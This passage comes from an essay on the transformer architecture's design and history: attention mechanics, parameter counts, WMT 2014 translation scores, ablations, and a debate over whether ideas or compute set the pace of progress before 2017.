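Without the division, one word takes practically all the weight, and the weights hardly respond to small changes in the scores, a response that backpropagation relies on. If $p$ is the weight on a word, it rises at a rate of $p(1-p)$ as the number entering the softmax for that word increases. That rate is about 0.0003 without the division and 0.22 with it. Division also shrinks any change in the raw score by a factor of 8, so the effective rate with division is 0.028, still about 80 times the rate without it.

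Real queries and keys aren't independent random numbers, and Vaswani and colleagues only suspected this mechanism. They cited an earlier comparison in which Bahdanau's scoring method did better than dot products without the division when the vectors had many dimensions. They didn't report results for a transformer trained without it.

### Several heads

A weighted average blurs the vectors it combines. In "The horses pull the carriage", the vector for "pull" needs information about both nouns. If one set of weights puts half on each noun, the result is the midpoint between their vectors, which hardly shows which noun does the pulling.

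The transformer therefore runs eight attention calculations side by side in each layer. Each one, called a head, has its own matrices, which project the 512 numbers down to queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each:

$$\text{head}_i = \text{Attention}(XW_i^Q,\, XW_i^K,\, XW_i^V)$$

$$\text{MultiHead} = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1, \ldots, \text{head}_8)\,W^O$$

The eight outputs, joined end to end, make 512 numbers again, and the matrix $W^O$ mixes them. One head can now fetch the subject while another fetches the object, and the results occupy different parts of the joined vector. Because each head works with vectors an eighth as long, the total computation is close to that of one full-width head. Eight months earlier, Kaiser and Bengio had pointed out the weakness of a single set of weights and suggested adding a second head.

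Plots of the trained encoder's fifth layer give some idea of what attention heads learn. For the word "making", many heads put weight on "more difficult", which completes the phrase several words later. For "its", two heads focus sharply and seem to find what the pronoun refers to. The plots cover only a few chosen sentences, so they don't show how often heads behave this way.

### Three kinds of attention and a mask

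The encoder and decoder each have six layers. Each encoder layer has a self-attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Each decoder layer has self-attention over the translation so far, then attention to the source sentence, then a feed-forward part. In the attention to the source, the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's final output.

Like the convolutional decoders, this one needs a mask to hide later words during training. Its input is the correct translation shifted one place to the right, after a marker that opens the sentence. To learn "le chat noir", it receives the marker, "le" and "chat", and at those three positions it has to predict "le", "chat" and "noir". At the second position it must predict "chat", which is also the third item of its own input. The mask replaces the scores of all later positions with minus infinity before the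 softmax, which gives them a weight of exactly zero:

| | Opening marker | le | chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weight without the mask | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Score with the mask | 2 | 1 | −∞ |
| Weight with the mask | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

Without the mask, two-thirds of the weight would go to the answer. The trained model still generates one token at a time, and Vaswani and colleagues list making generation less sequential as a goal for later research.

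### The feed-forward part, shortcuts and normalisation

Attention mixes information between positions but does little to each vector beyond averaging. The feed-forward part does the opposite. It takes one position at a time and applies

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first matrix expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, taking the maximum with zero replaces the negative numbers with zero, and the second matrix brings the result back to 512. The weights are the same for every position in a layer but differ between layers. SliceNet and decomposable attention had divided the work in a similar way, though decomposable attention went through the two steps once instead of six times.

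Around each of these parts the model adds a shortcut and a normalisation:

$$\text{output} = \text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Sublayer}(x))$$

The sum is a residual connection like those in ConvS2S. Layer normalisation then takes the 512 numbers of one position, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. For the vector (1, 2, 3, 6), the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the normalised vector is (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60) before the learned scale and shift. This keeps the numbers in a similar range however many layers they pass through. ConvS2S had used fixed multipliers such as $\sqrt{0.5}$ for this purpose.

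The base model's weights are spread fairly evenly over its parts. It has 18 attention layers, six in the encoder and twelve in the decoder, and each has four 512 by 512 matrices, counting all eight heads together.

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | 37,000 × 512 | 18.9 million |
| Attention | 18 × 4 × 512 × 512 | 18.9 million |
| Feed-forward | 12 × 2 × 512 × 2,048 | 25.2 million |

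These add up to 63 million parameters, close to the 65 million that Vaswani and colleagues give. The feed-forward layers hold the largest share.

### When self-attention is cheaper than recurrence

To justify the design, Vaswani and colleagues compare layer types by the amount of arithmetic, the number of sequential operations, and the longest path a signal must travel between two positions. Long paths make it hard to learn how distant words relate. In the table, $n$ is the sentence length in tokens, $d$ is the number of entries per vector, $k$ is the width of a convolution and $r$ is the number of neighbours in a restricted form of self-attention. The formulas give growth rates without constant factors. The third column uses $n = 30$, $d = 512$, $k = 3$ and $r = 10$.

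| Layer | Arithmetic | Example | Sequential operations | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $n^2 d$ | 0.46 million | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | 7.9 million | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional | $k n d^2$ | 23.6 million | constant | $\log_k n$ |
| Restricted self-attention | $r n d$ | 0.15 million | constant | $n/r$ |

Self-attention takes less computation than recurrence when $n^2 d$ is less than $n d^2$, that is, when $n$ is less than $d$. With vectors of 512 numbers, the two take the same amount at 512 tokens. A 30-token sentence is far below that length, as is a sentence of about 140 characters in ByteNet's format. For a 2,000-token document, self-attention would take about four times as much computation as recurrence. The restricted version would reduce this, but information would then need several layers to pass between distant words, as in a convolutional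 network.

The path length listed for convolution assumes dilated kernels like ByteNet's. With the plain kernels of ConvS2S, the path grows as $n/k$. Convolution needs as few sequential operations as self-attention, so the transformer's claimed advantages over ConvS2S are less computation per layer and shorter paths.

This comparison somewhat favors the transformer because it counts only the scores and averages. For a 30-token sentence, these take under 1 million multiplications per encoder layer, while the matrices that make the queries, keys, values and final mixture take about 31 million and the feed-forward part takes 63 million. An LSTM layer with 512 units has four transformations, each with one matrix for the current word and one for the previous state. It needs about 63 million multiplications in total, so a full transformer layer does about 50% more arithmetic than an LSTM layer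 of the same width. The transformer's advantage is that it does this arithmetic in a few large matrix multiplications, while the LSTM needs 30 sequential steps.

### Training and translation scores

Each training step used sentence pairs containing about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens, spread over eight P100 GPUs, and training the base model took 12 hours. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, rose linearly to about 0.0007 over the first 4,000 steps, then fell with the inverse square root of the step number, to about 0.00014 at step 100,000.

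Dropout and label smoothing kept the network from fitting the training sentences too closely. The base model used a dropout rate of 10%. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct token at about 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the remaining tenth over the rest of the vocabulary. This makes the network's predictions less certain, which worsens its perplexity but improves its translations.

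The big model has 1,024-dimensional vectors, feed-forward layers with an inner size of 4,096, and 16 attention heads, and it trained for 300,000 steps. For the final test, Vaswani and colleagues averaged the base model's weights over its last five checkpoints, saved ten minutes apart, and the big model's weights over its last twenty. They then used beam search with a beam size of four.

These are the WMT 2014 scores that they list, apart from ByteNet and an older recurrent model:

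| System | English-German | English-French |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 26.03 | 40.56 |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 (41.0 in the conference paper) |

On English-German, the base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles of several networks, and the big model beat the best ensemble by two points. That margin is larger than the 1.2-point difference between two scoring methods applied to one system in 2014. Schlag and colleagues later trained their own standard transformer and got 27.7 on the same test, so the gain doesn't seem to be due to one group's scoring.

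On English-French, however, the base model scored 38.1, below every other system in the table, probably because it made too few passes over the training data. Its 100,000 steps of 25,000 source tokens came to 2.5 billion tokens. At about 28 tokens per sentence, that is some 20 passes over the 4.5 million German pairs but only two or three over the 36 million French ones. The network was also small for so much data.

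### Which English-French score is right?

The big model's English-French score differs between versions of the paper. In the published conference version, Vaswani and colleagues report 41.0 in the abstract, results table and text. The current arXiv version has 41.8 in the abstract and results table but still has 41.0 in the discussion of the result, probably because nobody updated it. Another arXiv draft has 41.2 in the abstract and 41.0 in the table. The abstract on a proceedings index page has 41.1, and only 27.5 for English-German, from a model with 165 million weights. That abstract is probably from an early draft, in which case the English-German score rose by almost a point before the final version.

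None of these versions explains the rise from 41.0 to 41.8, which changes one conclusion. At 41.0, the transformer beat every earlier single model but lost narrowly to the ensembles of GNMT and ConvS2S, whereas at 41.8 it beat those too. Its lead over the best earlier single model in the table is between 0.4 and 1.2 points, small enough that a difference in scoring could account for much of it. The evidence in 2017 that the transformer translated better therefore came mainly from English-German, which had the smaller training set.

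### What happened when they changed one part

Vaswani and colleagues also trained variants of the base model and scored them on development data, the previous year's English-German test set, without averaging saved weights, so the scores are lower than on the main test.

| Change to the base model | BLEU | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | |
| 1 head | 24.9 | −0.9 |
| 4 heads | 25.5 | −0.3 |
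| 16 heads | 25.8 | 0 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 | −0.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 | −0.7 |
| 2 layers in each half | 23.7 | −2.1 |
| 4 layers | 25.3 | −0.5 |
| 8 layers | 25.5 | −0.3 |
| Vectors of 256 numbers | 24.5 | −1.3 |
| Vectors of 1,024 numbers | 26.0 | +0.2 |
| Feed-forward size 1,024 | 25.4 | −0.4 |
| Feed-forward size 4,096 | 26.2 | +0.4 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | −1.2 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 | −0.5 |
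| Big model | 26.4 | +0.6 |

The variants with different numbers of heads all do about the same amount of computation, because the vectors in each head get shorter as heads are added. Shrinking the keys alone also hurt the results. Vaswani and colleagues took this as a sign that matching queries to keys is hard, and that a more elaborate function than a dot product might do better. Replacing the sine and cosine waves with learned position vectors gave nearly identical results.

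Depth made the largest difference, with six layers scoring 2.1 points higher than two. Eight layers scored lower than six, even though their perplexity was slightly better, at 4.88 against 4.92. The paper gives one score per setting and doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated runs, so differences of three or four tenths of a point don't mean much.

If these changes had lowered the score by the same amounts on the main test, where the full base model scored 27.3, the model would have scored about 26.4 with one head, level with the ensemble of eight ConvS2S models. It would have scored about 26.1 without dropout. With only two layers it would have scored about 25.2, level with a single ConvS2S, which had 15 layers in each half. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that a version without multi-head attention, or a much shallower one, would still have looked promising to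 a group trying self-attention for the first time.

Vaswani and colleagues don't report scores for the model without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the residual connections, layer normalisation or the learning-rate warm-up, so the paper doesn't show which of these the model needed in order to train at all.

One draft of "Attention Is All You Need" includes an experiment on the feed-forward part. The formula for this part resembles attention in which the keys and values are fixed weights instead of vectors computed from the sentence. The researchers replaced every feed-forward part with such an attention layer and kept the number of weights the same. Two versions scored 25.5 and 25.9, compared with 25.8 for the base model, but each training step took about 30% longer, and training took 16 hours instead of 12.

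### A test outside translation

The arXiv version adds an experiment on constituency parsing, which divides a sentence into nested phrases, such as a noun phrase inside a verb phrase. The output is much longer than the input and must follow strict nesting rules. Recurrent encoder-decoders had done poorly on this task when training data was scarce.

Vaswani and colleagues also trained a four-layer transformer to parse English, which means dividing sentences into their nested phrases. They used about 40,000 hand-annotated sentences from the Wall Street Journal and changed little from their translation model beyond the dropout, learning rate and beam size. The transformer's F1 score was 91.3 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the model's phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that it found. An earlier recurrent encoder-decoder had scored 88.3 on the same data, and the best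 parser trained in a comparable way had scored 91.7. With about 17 million extra sentences that other parsers had annotated automatically, the transformer reached 92.7, compared with 93.3 for a specialised recurrent grammar model.

The margins were modest, but the model had been tuned for translation, a different kind of problem. The result was early evidence that the design might be useful for other tasks.

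### What was new

Most of the transformer's parts came from earlier models. This table lists the main ones that had already appeared in the translation literature.

| Part | Earlier use | Change in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the source in every decoder layer | ConvS2S | Eight heads instead of one |
| Dot-product scores | Stanford attention models, decomposable attention | Division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ |
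| Separate keys and values | Memory networks, ConvS2S | Separate learned projections for every head |
| Self-attention | Edinburgh reading model, decomposable attention | Main layer of a deep encoder and decoder |
| Masking of later words | ByteNet, ConvS2S | Applied to attention scores |
| Position vectors added to word vectors | Memory networks, ConvS2S | Fixed waves instead of learned vectors |
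| Residual connections | ByteNet, ConvS2S | None |

Layer normalisation, dropout, label smoothing, the Adam training algorithm and the splitting of words into pieces also came from other people's work, with little or no change.

Few parts of the design were new. The main one was using only self-attention to connect words within a sentence, in a network that generates text. Vaswani and colleagues believed theirs was the first such model. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ was a small addition to a known formula. Multi-head attention had a partial precedent in the several sets of weights that Lin and colleagues used to condense a sentence, but the outputs of those sets did not feed further layers of the same kind. The warm-up schedule for the learning rate helped get the stack to train.

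In a note on contributions, Vaswani and colleagues credit Jakob Uszkoreit, who had worked on decomposable attention, with the idea of replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. They credit Noam Shazeer, who had worked on Google's mixture-of-experts model, with scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the sinusoidal position encodings. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first working versions of the transformer.

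### What survives in current language models

Most large language models from 2025 and 2026 with published designs still use masked multi-head self-attention, dot products divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, a feed-forward network at each position, and residual connections around the attention and feed-forward layers. They usually drop the encoder, because a single stack of masked layers can continue any text, including a request to translate.

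Other parts of the design have changed since 2017. Normalisation now usually comes before each part instead of after it, which makes deep stacks easier to train. Many models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, instead of adding waves to the word vectors, so that each dot product reflects the distance between two words. The feed-forward part often has a gate like the one in ConvS2S, and in many of the largest models it is a mixture of experts, of which only a few run for each token. Several heads often share one set of keys and values to save memory when the model generates long texts. Some recent models also replace part of their self-attention with layers whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, including descendants of the linear attention that Schlag and colleagues traced back to 1991.

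## The case that new ideas set the pace

Those who think new ideas set the pace have a good answer to the objection that very little of the transformer was new in June 2017. Researchers could know all the parts without knowing which to combine and which to leave out, and those who knew them best kept a recurrent or convolutional layer in the middle of their models for almost three years. On this view, the delay was the time the field needed to find each weakness, think of a solution, and stop treating attention as an add-on.

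### One weakness at a time

The work from 2014 to 2017 looks like a series of repairs. One vector couldn't hold a long sentence, so the Montreal group gave the decoder a weighted average of all the source words. The recurrent layers still processed one word at a time, so DeepMind and Facebook replaced them with convolutions. Convolutions needed many layers to connect distant words, which self-attention could do in one.

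The essay *you could have invented transformers* gives a similar account of language models, in which each failure suggests what to try next. It starts from a 2003 design that predicts the next word from a small fixed window of words. The design works with a three-word window, but a ten-word window needs far too many weights. A convolution solves that problem by sliding one shared set of weights along the text. Averaging all the word vectors in the window is another option, but it works badly.

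The essay's writer already knew the outcome, and the title makes the opposite point, that anyone could have found the design. A chain of repairs also fits the other explanations, since someone had to train each model to see it fail. A long wait between a weakness becoming obvious and someone answering it would support the case that new ideas set the pace.

| Weakness | Plain by | First answer in translation | Wait |
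|---|---|---|---|
| One vector loses the content of long sentences | September 2014 | Attention, September 2014 | Days or weeks |
| Recurrent layers take one step per word | 2014 at the latest | ByteNet, October 2016 | 25 months |
| A single softmax tends to pick out one item | October 2016 | Multi-head attention, June 2017 | 8 months |

The 25-month wait is the best evidence that new ideas set the pace. The formula for a recurrent network shows that its steps must be computed in order, so nobody had to train a model to discover this. The Montreal group already had a convolutional encoder in September 2014, but two years passed before Facebook's group combined one with attention.

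The delay before multi-head attention was shorter but stranger. Kaiser and Bengio suggested it in October 2016, and adding a second head to an attention model takes little programming. But at the time they were arguing that convolutional memory might replace attention altogether, and DeepMind's ByteNet dropped attention the same month. Eight months before the transformer, two of the best-equipped groups in the field were trying to do without attention, its central component.

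### What the people closest to it expected

Bahdanau was as well placed as anyone to see what attention could do. In an email that Karpathy published, he writes that he "did not have the foresight" to use it at a lower level, as a network's core operation for building representations. When he read the transformer paper, he told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead. So he recognized the idea as right immediately, but had not thought of it himself in nearly three years. In March 2017 his old laboratory was still putting attention on top of an LSTM.

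Jakob Uszkoreit told Steven Levy, for a 2024 Wired history of the transformer paper, that he began pursuing self-attention in about 2014. People doubted the idea because it discarded the network designs everyone was using. The doubters included his father, Hans Uszkoreit, a well-known computational linguist. Jakob persuaded a few colleagues at Google to try it, which led to the 2016 entailment paper. He wanted to go further, but his co-authors preferred to apply what they had to Google's products. Mat Kelcey, another Google researcher, told the transformer team that he was not sure their model would work.

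Even after the transformer had been shown to work, Uszkoreit wrote in August 2017 that recurrent networks were at the core of the leading approaches to translation, language modelling and question answering. He was introducing the transformer as their rival, so he had some reason to exaggerate their dominance, but his description was fair.

This testimony supports a slightly different claim from the one it is usually cited for. If Uszkoreit had the idea in 2014, it was available for most of the period, but too few people believed in it to build a full translation model. More thinking would have helped only if it changed people's minds, and entailment scores half a point higher were not going to change many. A good translation score would have, but getting one required somebody to do the work that the doubters thought was a waste of time.

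The result in "Attention Is All You Need" surprised at least some of the team. At a 2024 panel that NVIDIA hosted and wrote up, with seven of the paper's eight authors, Llion Jones said that they had begun removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and it got better. They chose the title after they realised how much of the performance came from attention.

### How big a break was it?

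People who argue about the speed of AI progress disagree on whether the transformer was a break from recurrent networks or a small change to them. If it was a small change, the view that new ideas set the pace is hard to defend, because a small change shouldn't take thirty-three months.

Removing the LSTM from an attention-based translation model leaves a model that can't translate, so the transformer was more than a small edit, even though attention over LSTM states was already popular. In Bahdanau's network, the recurrent encoder lets the words of the source affect each other. Without it, "bank" gets the same vector in "river bank" and "investment bank", and the decoder can only average vectors of isolated words. The network also loses word order. To repair this, a designer has to add self-attention and position vectors, stack several layers so that words can combine in more than one round,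 add a mask to the decoder, and find a way to train the stack. Each of these had a precedent by 2017, but together they are a lot of work.

Those who see the transformer as a break with earlier models cite what happened afterwards. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared LSTMs with transformers of similar size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later words, where there was more context to use. They argue that recurrent networks would have stopped improving enough to justify larger budgets, and that without the transformer there would have been no GPT-3.

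That may be true, but how much the transformer mattered is a separate question from how hard it was to find. Nobody could see those curves in 2016. Recurrent networks were also still improving with size when the transformer appeared, as Google's mixture-of-experts model had shown in January 2017. Noam Shazeer, who worked on both models, made a milder comparison at the NVIDIA panel, likening recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion. He said that the industrial revolution could have run on steam but "it would just have been a pain."

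The evidence for a break is even weaker in translation. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) gave the LSTM the transformer's other features, including several attention heads, layer normalisation and label smoothing. Several of the transformer's developers took part. The improved LSTM scored about 28.5 on WMT 2014 English-German, slightly better than the 27.9 or so of a transformer trained for comparison. ConvS2S and GNMT had scored around 25 a year or two earlier. *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2019) replaced the transformer's self-attention layers with a new kind of convolution, kept most of the rest, and reached 29.7.

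These later groups had better training recipes and more time to tune, so self-attention may still have contributed in 2017. But their scores suggest that a good part of the jump from 25 to 28 came from the parts around it. In translation, the supply of those parts seems to have mattered more, and the change of outlook less, than Bahdanau's reaction implies.

### When each part became available

The table gives dates for the main techniques that Vaswani and colleagues took from other researchers, except older ones such as dropout. Adam is a training method that sets each weight's step size using the recent history of that weight's gradients.

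| Part | First posted | Where it came from | Age in June 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the source | September 2014 | Translation, Montreal | 33 months |
| Adam | December 2014 | General training methods, Amsterdam and Toronto | 30 months |
| Subword tokens | August 2015 | Translation, Edinburgh | 22 months |
| Label smoothing | December 2015 | Image recognition, Google | 18 months |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | Image recognition, Microsoft | 18 months |
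| Intra-attention | January 2016 | Reading comprehension and language modelling, Edinburgh | 17 months |
| Intra-attention without recurrence | June 2016 | Entailment, Google | 12 months |
| Layer normalisation | July 2016 | Training of recurrent networks, Toronto | 11 months |
| Tied embeddings | August 2016 | Language modelling, Tel Aviv | 10 months |

The paper on tied embeddings, which use one matrix for both input and output words, came out on 20 August 2016, so the full set of ideas had existed for 296 days when the transformer paper came out.

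If every part was necessary, nobody could have built this exact model in the first 23 months of the period, and the field then assembled it in only ten. This is about the best case one can make for ideas. It means that much of the delay was the time people in half a dozen places needed to invent the parts, and most of them were not trying to replace recurrence in translation.

### Which parts it could have done without

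The argument depends on the parts being necessary, and several clearly weren't.

Tied embeddings mainly reduce the number of weights, and many large language models now keep the input and output matrices separate. Label smoothing added half a BLEU point in the transformer paper's ablation. Subword tokens added more. The Edinburgh group reported a gain of about one point on English-German over a system that looked up rare words in a dictionary. But using whole-word tokens would have hurt the transformer roughly as much as its rivals, and researchers have since trained transformers on single characters and bytes.

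Whether Adam was necessary is harder to judge. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2020) found in *Why Are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* that plain gradient descent trains attention models noticeably worse. But the Montreal group was already using an older adaptive method, Adadelta, in September 2014. Shazeer later helped develop a replacement for Adam that trained a translation transformer about as well with less memory. So the transformer needed some adaptive method, and one was available from the start.

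Layer normalisation matters most for the dates because it came late. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) showed in *Fixup Initialization* that carefully chosen starting weights can replace it, and they trained translation transformers that way. ConvS2S had used fixed multipliers instead. Some way of keeping the network's numbers in range was necessary, but it didn't have to be layer normalisation.

Residual connections are the hardest to do without. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), He, Martens and colleagues trained deep transformers without them, but only with specially designed starting weights and about five times as many training steps. But the idea existed in a simple form before December 2015, since the memory network of March 2015 used the same kind of addition between its hops.

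Only self-attention remains, and the convolutional model of 2019 worked without it. Domhan (2018) found in *How Much Attention Do You Need?* that self-attention mattered much more in the encoder than in the decoder, where a recurrent or convolutional layer usually did as well.

Almost every part was replaceable, so the earliest possible starting date moves back in time. A group that controlled the size of its numbers without layer normalisation could have started in December 2015, once residual connections were public. Waiting for parts would then account for 15 of the 33 months, or 22 if layer normalisation was necessary in practice. The other 11 to 18 months need another explanation, such as a lack of belief in the idea, slow experiments or slow chips.

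These later experiments are limited as evidence because the researchers all began with a transformer that worked. They could remove one part, watch what happened and adjust the rest until the score recovered. In 2016 nobody had a working model to compare against, and if a deep self-attention network had failed to train, researchers would have had few clues about why.

The learning-rate warm-up is a good example. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, traced the need for it to the placement of the normalisation after the residual addition instead of before the layer. That placement produces very large gradients at the start of training, so a normal learning rate can make training fail. Moving the normalisation before the layer made the warm-up unnecessary. A group that built the 2017 design in late 2016 without the warm-up could easily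 have concluded that self-attention doesn't work for translation, and anyone who already doubted the idea would have accepted that result and moved on.

The claims that each part was replaceable and that the combination was hard to find can both be true. The second is the better argument that new ideas set the pace, but it also gives considerable support to the rival explanation, because finding a working combination requires trying many of them.

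### Several people had the same ideas at once

The strongest objection is that different groups kept arriving at similar ideas at about the same time. Three groups developed forms of attention within seven weeks in 2014, three posted convolutional translation models in October and November 2016, and attention within a sentence appeared at Edinburgh and Google within five months. If several people have an idea almost as soon as it is possible, then the insight wasn't scarce, and something else determined when the idea became possible.

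Bahdanau takes this side in the same email. He thinks attention would soon have been discovered without him, calling it a nearly obvious idea that needed GPUs fast enough to make people take deep learning research seriously. People who quote his remark that he lacked the foresight for the transformer tend to leave out his view that attention required very little foresight.

Attention had several inventors and the transformer came from only one team, but that difference doesn't show how close other groups were to the transformer. After June 2017, any group near the same design would have read the paper and built on it, so nobody can tell whether the next team was two months or two years behind. ConvS2S had appeared only five weeks earlier with most of the transformer's parts other than self-attention, so its builders would mainly have had to replace its convolutions with self-attention. They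 might have done so by the end of 2017, or they might have kept improving convolutions, which were working well for them.

A better reply is that the ideas with several inventors addressed problems everyone could see, such as poor translations of long sentences and slow recurrent layers. Replacing recurrence with attention was different, because by early 2017 the recurrent and convolutional models were setting records and didn't seem to need replacing. On this reading, ideas came quickly when there was an obvious failure to fix and slowly when there wasn't. That fits the dates fairly well, although the pattern is based on only a handful of cases.

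### Memory and success

Most of the evidence about foresight and doubt comes from people talking years later about a paper that made them famous, and doubt makes a better story once the idea has succeeded. Colleagues also doubted many proposals in 2014 that went nowhere, but no journalist has gone back to collect those conversations, so it is hard to tell whether the doubt about self-attention was unusual or unreasonable. Kelcey's remark is what a sensible person would say about most research projects.

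Some of the recollections are more suspect than others. Uszkoreit's account flatters him, since it makes him the one who saw it coming. Bahdanau's admission is more believable because it is unflattering. At the NVIDIA panel, Aidan Gomez said the ambition to handle every kind of data was there "on day zero". That sounds like hindsight, but the 2017 paper does close with plans to extend the model to images, audio and video.

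What people wrote at the time is the best check. In June 2016 Parikh, Uszkoreit and their colleagues presented self-attention as an optional extra, and their paper contains no hint that it could replace recurrent networks in translation. Either Uszkoreit's conviction was weaker then than he remembers, or his co-authors and the usual caution of a conference paper kept it out of the text. Kaiser and Bengio's October paper is firmer evidence, because they put their doubts about attention in print and Kaiser changed course within months. His quick change suggests that he, at least, did not hold the old outlook very deeply, and that a few good results were enough to shift it.

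## The case that experiment cycles in a few groups set the pace

If a few good results were enough to change Kaiser's mind, the pace depended on how quickly researchers could get those results. No theory predicted which combinations of parts would train, so they had to try them. Those who think experiments set the pace argue that finding a design with a dozen interacting parts was bound to take years at one result every week or two.

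### How long one model took to train

The table gives the time to train one model, with figures from each model's own paper unless noted below. A GPU-day is one GPU running for one day. The chips differed a lot in speed, so GPU-days from different years are only roughly comparable.

| Model | First posted | Language pair | Hardware | Time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's four-layer LSTM | September 2014 | English-French | 8 GPUs | about 10 days | 80 |
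| Montreal attention model | September 2014 | English-French | 1 GPU, as Cho recalls | about 5 days | 5 |
| GNMT, main training stage | September 2016 | English-French | 96 K80s | about 6 days | 576 |
| ByteNet | October 2016 | English-German | not given | not given | |
| Mixture-of-experts model | January 2017 | English-French | equivalent to 96 K80s | about 5 days | about 490 |
| ConvS2S | May 2017 | English-German | 1 M40 | 18.5 days | 18.5 |
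| ConvS2S | May 2017 | English-French | 8 GPUs | about 37 days | 296 |
| Transformer, base | June 2017 | English-German | 8 P100s | 12 hours | 4 |
| Transformer, big | June 2017 | English-German | 8 P100s | 3.5 days | 28 |

Kalchbrenner and colleagues give no training time or hardware for ByteNet. The figure for the mixture-of-experts model, introduced in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), is converted from an estimate of computation. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that training this model on English-French took 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, compared with 1.4 × 10²⁰ for GNMT. GNMT's 96 GPUs would have taken about five days to perform 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

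In 2014, Sutskever and colleagues trained their model on eight GPUs because one GPU processed only about 1,700 words per second, which they called too slow for their purposes. Their training set had 652 million words, counting both languages, and they went through it 7.5 times. That made 4.9 billion words, which would have taken 33 days on one GPU. They gave each of the four LSTM layers its own GPU, divided the output vocabulary among the other four, and reached 6,300 words per second. Eight GPUs were only 3.7 times as fast as one, and a run still took about ten days.

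Published results usually took more than one training run. The best-known score of 2014 came from combining five of these networks, which took about 400 GPU-days to train. Bahdanau and colleagues trained four models for about five days each, or nearly three weeks on one GPU, and then trained the best one for longer. Gehring and colleagues averaged their ConvS2S scores over three runs. Each English-French run took 37 days on eight GPUs, so a single eight-GPU machine would have needed almost four months for all three.

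Few places could work on this scale. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind built five of the seven systems in the table, Facebook built another, and only the Montreal model came from a university. In July 2017, a month after the transformer appeared, Miceli Barone, Helcl and colleagues published *Deep Architectures for Neural Machine Translation*, which they described as the first thorough comparison of ways to make recurrent translation models deeper. They worked at Edinburgh and Prague and used a single-GPU machine. Their best design gained 1.5 BLEU points on average over a shallow network, about as much as the Stanford group had gained from dropout in 2015.

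Researchers did not need a full training run to reject a design, though. They could stop a bad run early by watching perplexity on held-out data, or test the design on less data first. Gehring and colleagues trained a small ConvS2S for sentence summarisation in one night on one GPU, and an English-Romanian model in about a week. Researchers could therefore reject many designs within a day or two. Showing that a design beat the best existing models on WMT 2014 took much longer.

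### Google's production system of 2016

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes GNMT, which Google built to replace the phrase-based system behind Google Translate. The paper, which has 31 authors including Kaiser, names slow training as one reason that neural systems had trailed phrase-based ones, and says this slows "the rate of experimental turnaround time and innovation." The team had more GPUs than almost anyone else in the field and was writing in September 2016, before there was a transformer to explain, so the paper is better evidence than most later recollections.

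GNMT is a much deeper version of the 2014 design, an LSTM encoder-decoder with attention. Its encoder and decoder each have eight layers of 1,024 units. Wu and colleagues found that plain LSTM stacks worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight, so they added residual connections between the layers. They also split words into pieces, which raised the English-German score from 23.12 with whole words to 24.61.

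GNMT was so deep that it was slow to train on one GPU, so Google put each layer on a different GPU and overlapped the layers' work. Once one layer has processed the first word, the next layer can start on that word while the layer below moves on to the second. This only works if the lower layer reads the sentence in one direction, because a two-directional layer can't finish its output for the first word until it has read the whole sentence. Only the bottom layer of the GNMT encoder is two-directional. For a 30-word sentence, that layer takes 30 steps and the seven overlapping layers above it take another 36, for a total of 66. If all eight layers were two-directional, each would have to wait for the one below to finish, and the encoder would need 240 steps.

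Wu and colleagues made a similar choice in the decoder. The attention uses the output of the bottom decoder layer, so the next word can start as soon as that layer is ready. If it used the top layer, as the Stanford model did, each word would have to pass through all eight layers before the next could start. They say that spreading the model over GPUs limited which designs they could use. In both cases they chose a design that trained fast enough, and they don't report whether the slower one would have translated better.

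Twelve copies of the network, each on eight GPUs, trained on their own batches of 128 sentence pairs and updated one shared set of weights without waiting for each other. The main English-French stage took about six days on these 96 GPUs. A second stage, which used reinforcement learning to directly raise a score similar to BLEU, took about three more days.

That second stage shows how easily a week of GPU time could go into the wrong thing. It raised the English-French BLEU score by almost a point, but on English-German the score fell slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60. Wu and colleagues then asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 translated sentences from 0 to 6:

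| English-French system | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| GNMT ensemble, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| GNMT ensemble, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | | 4.82 |

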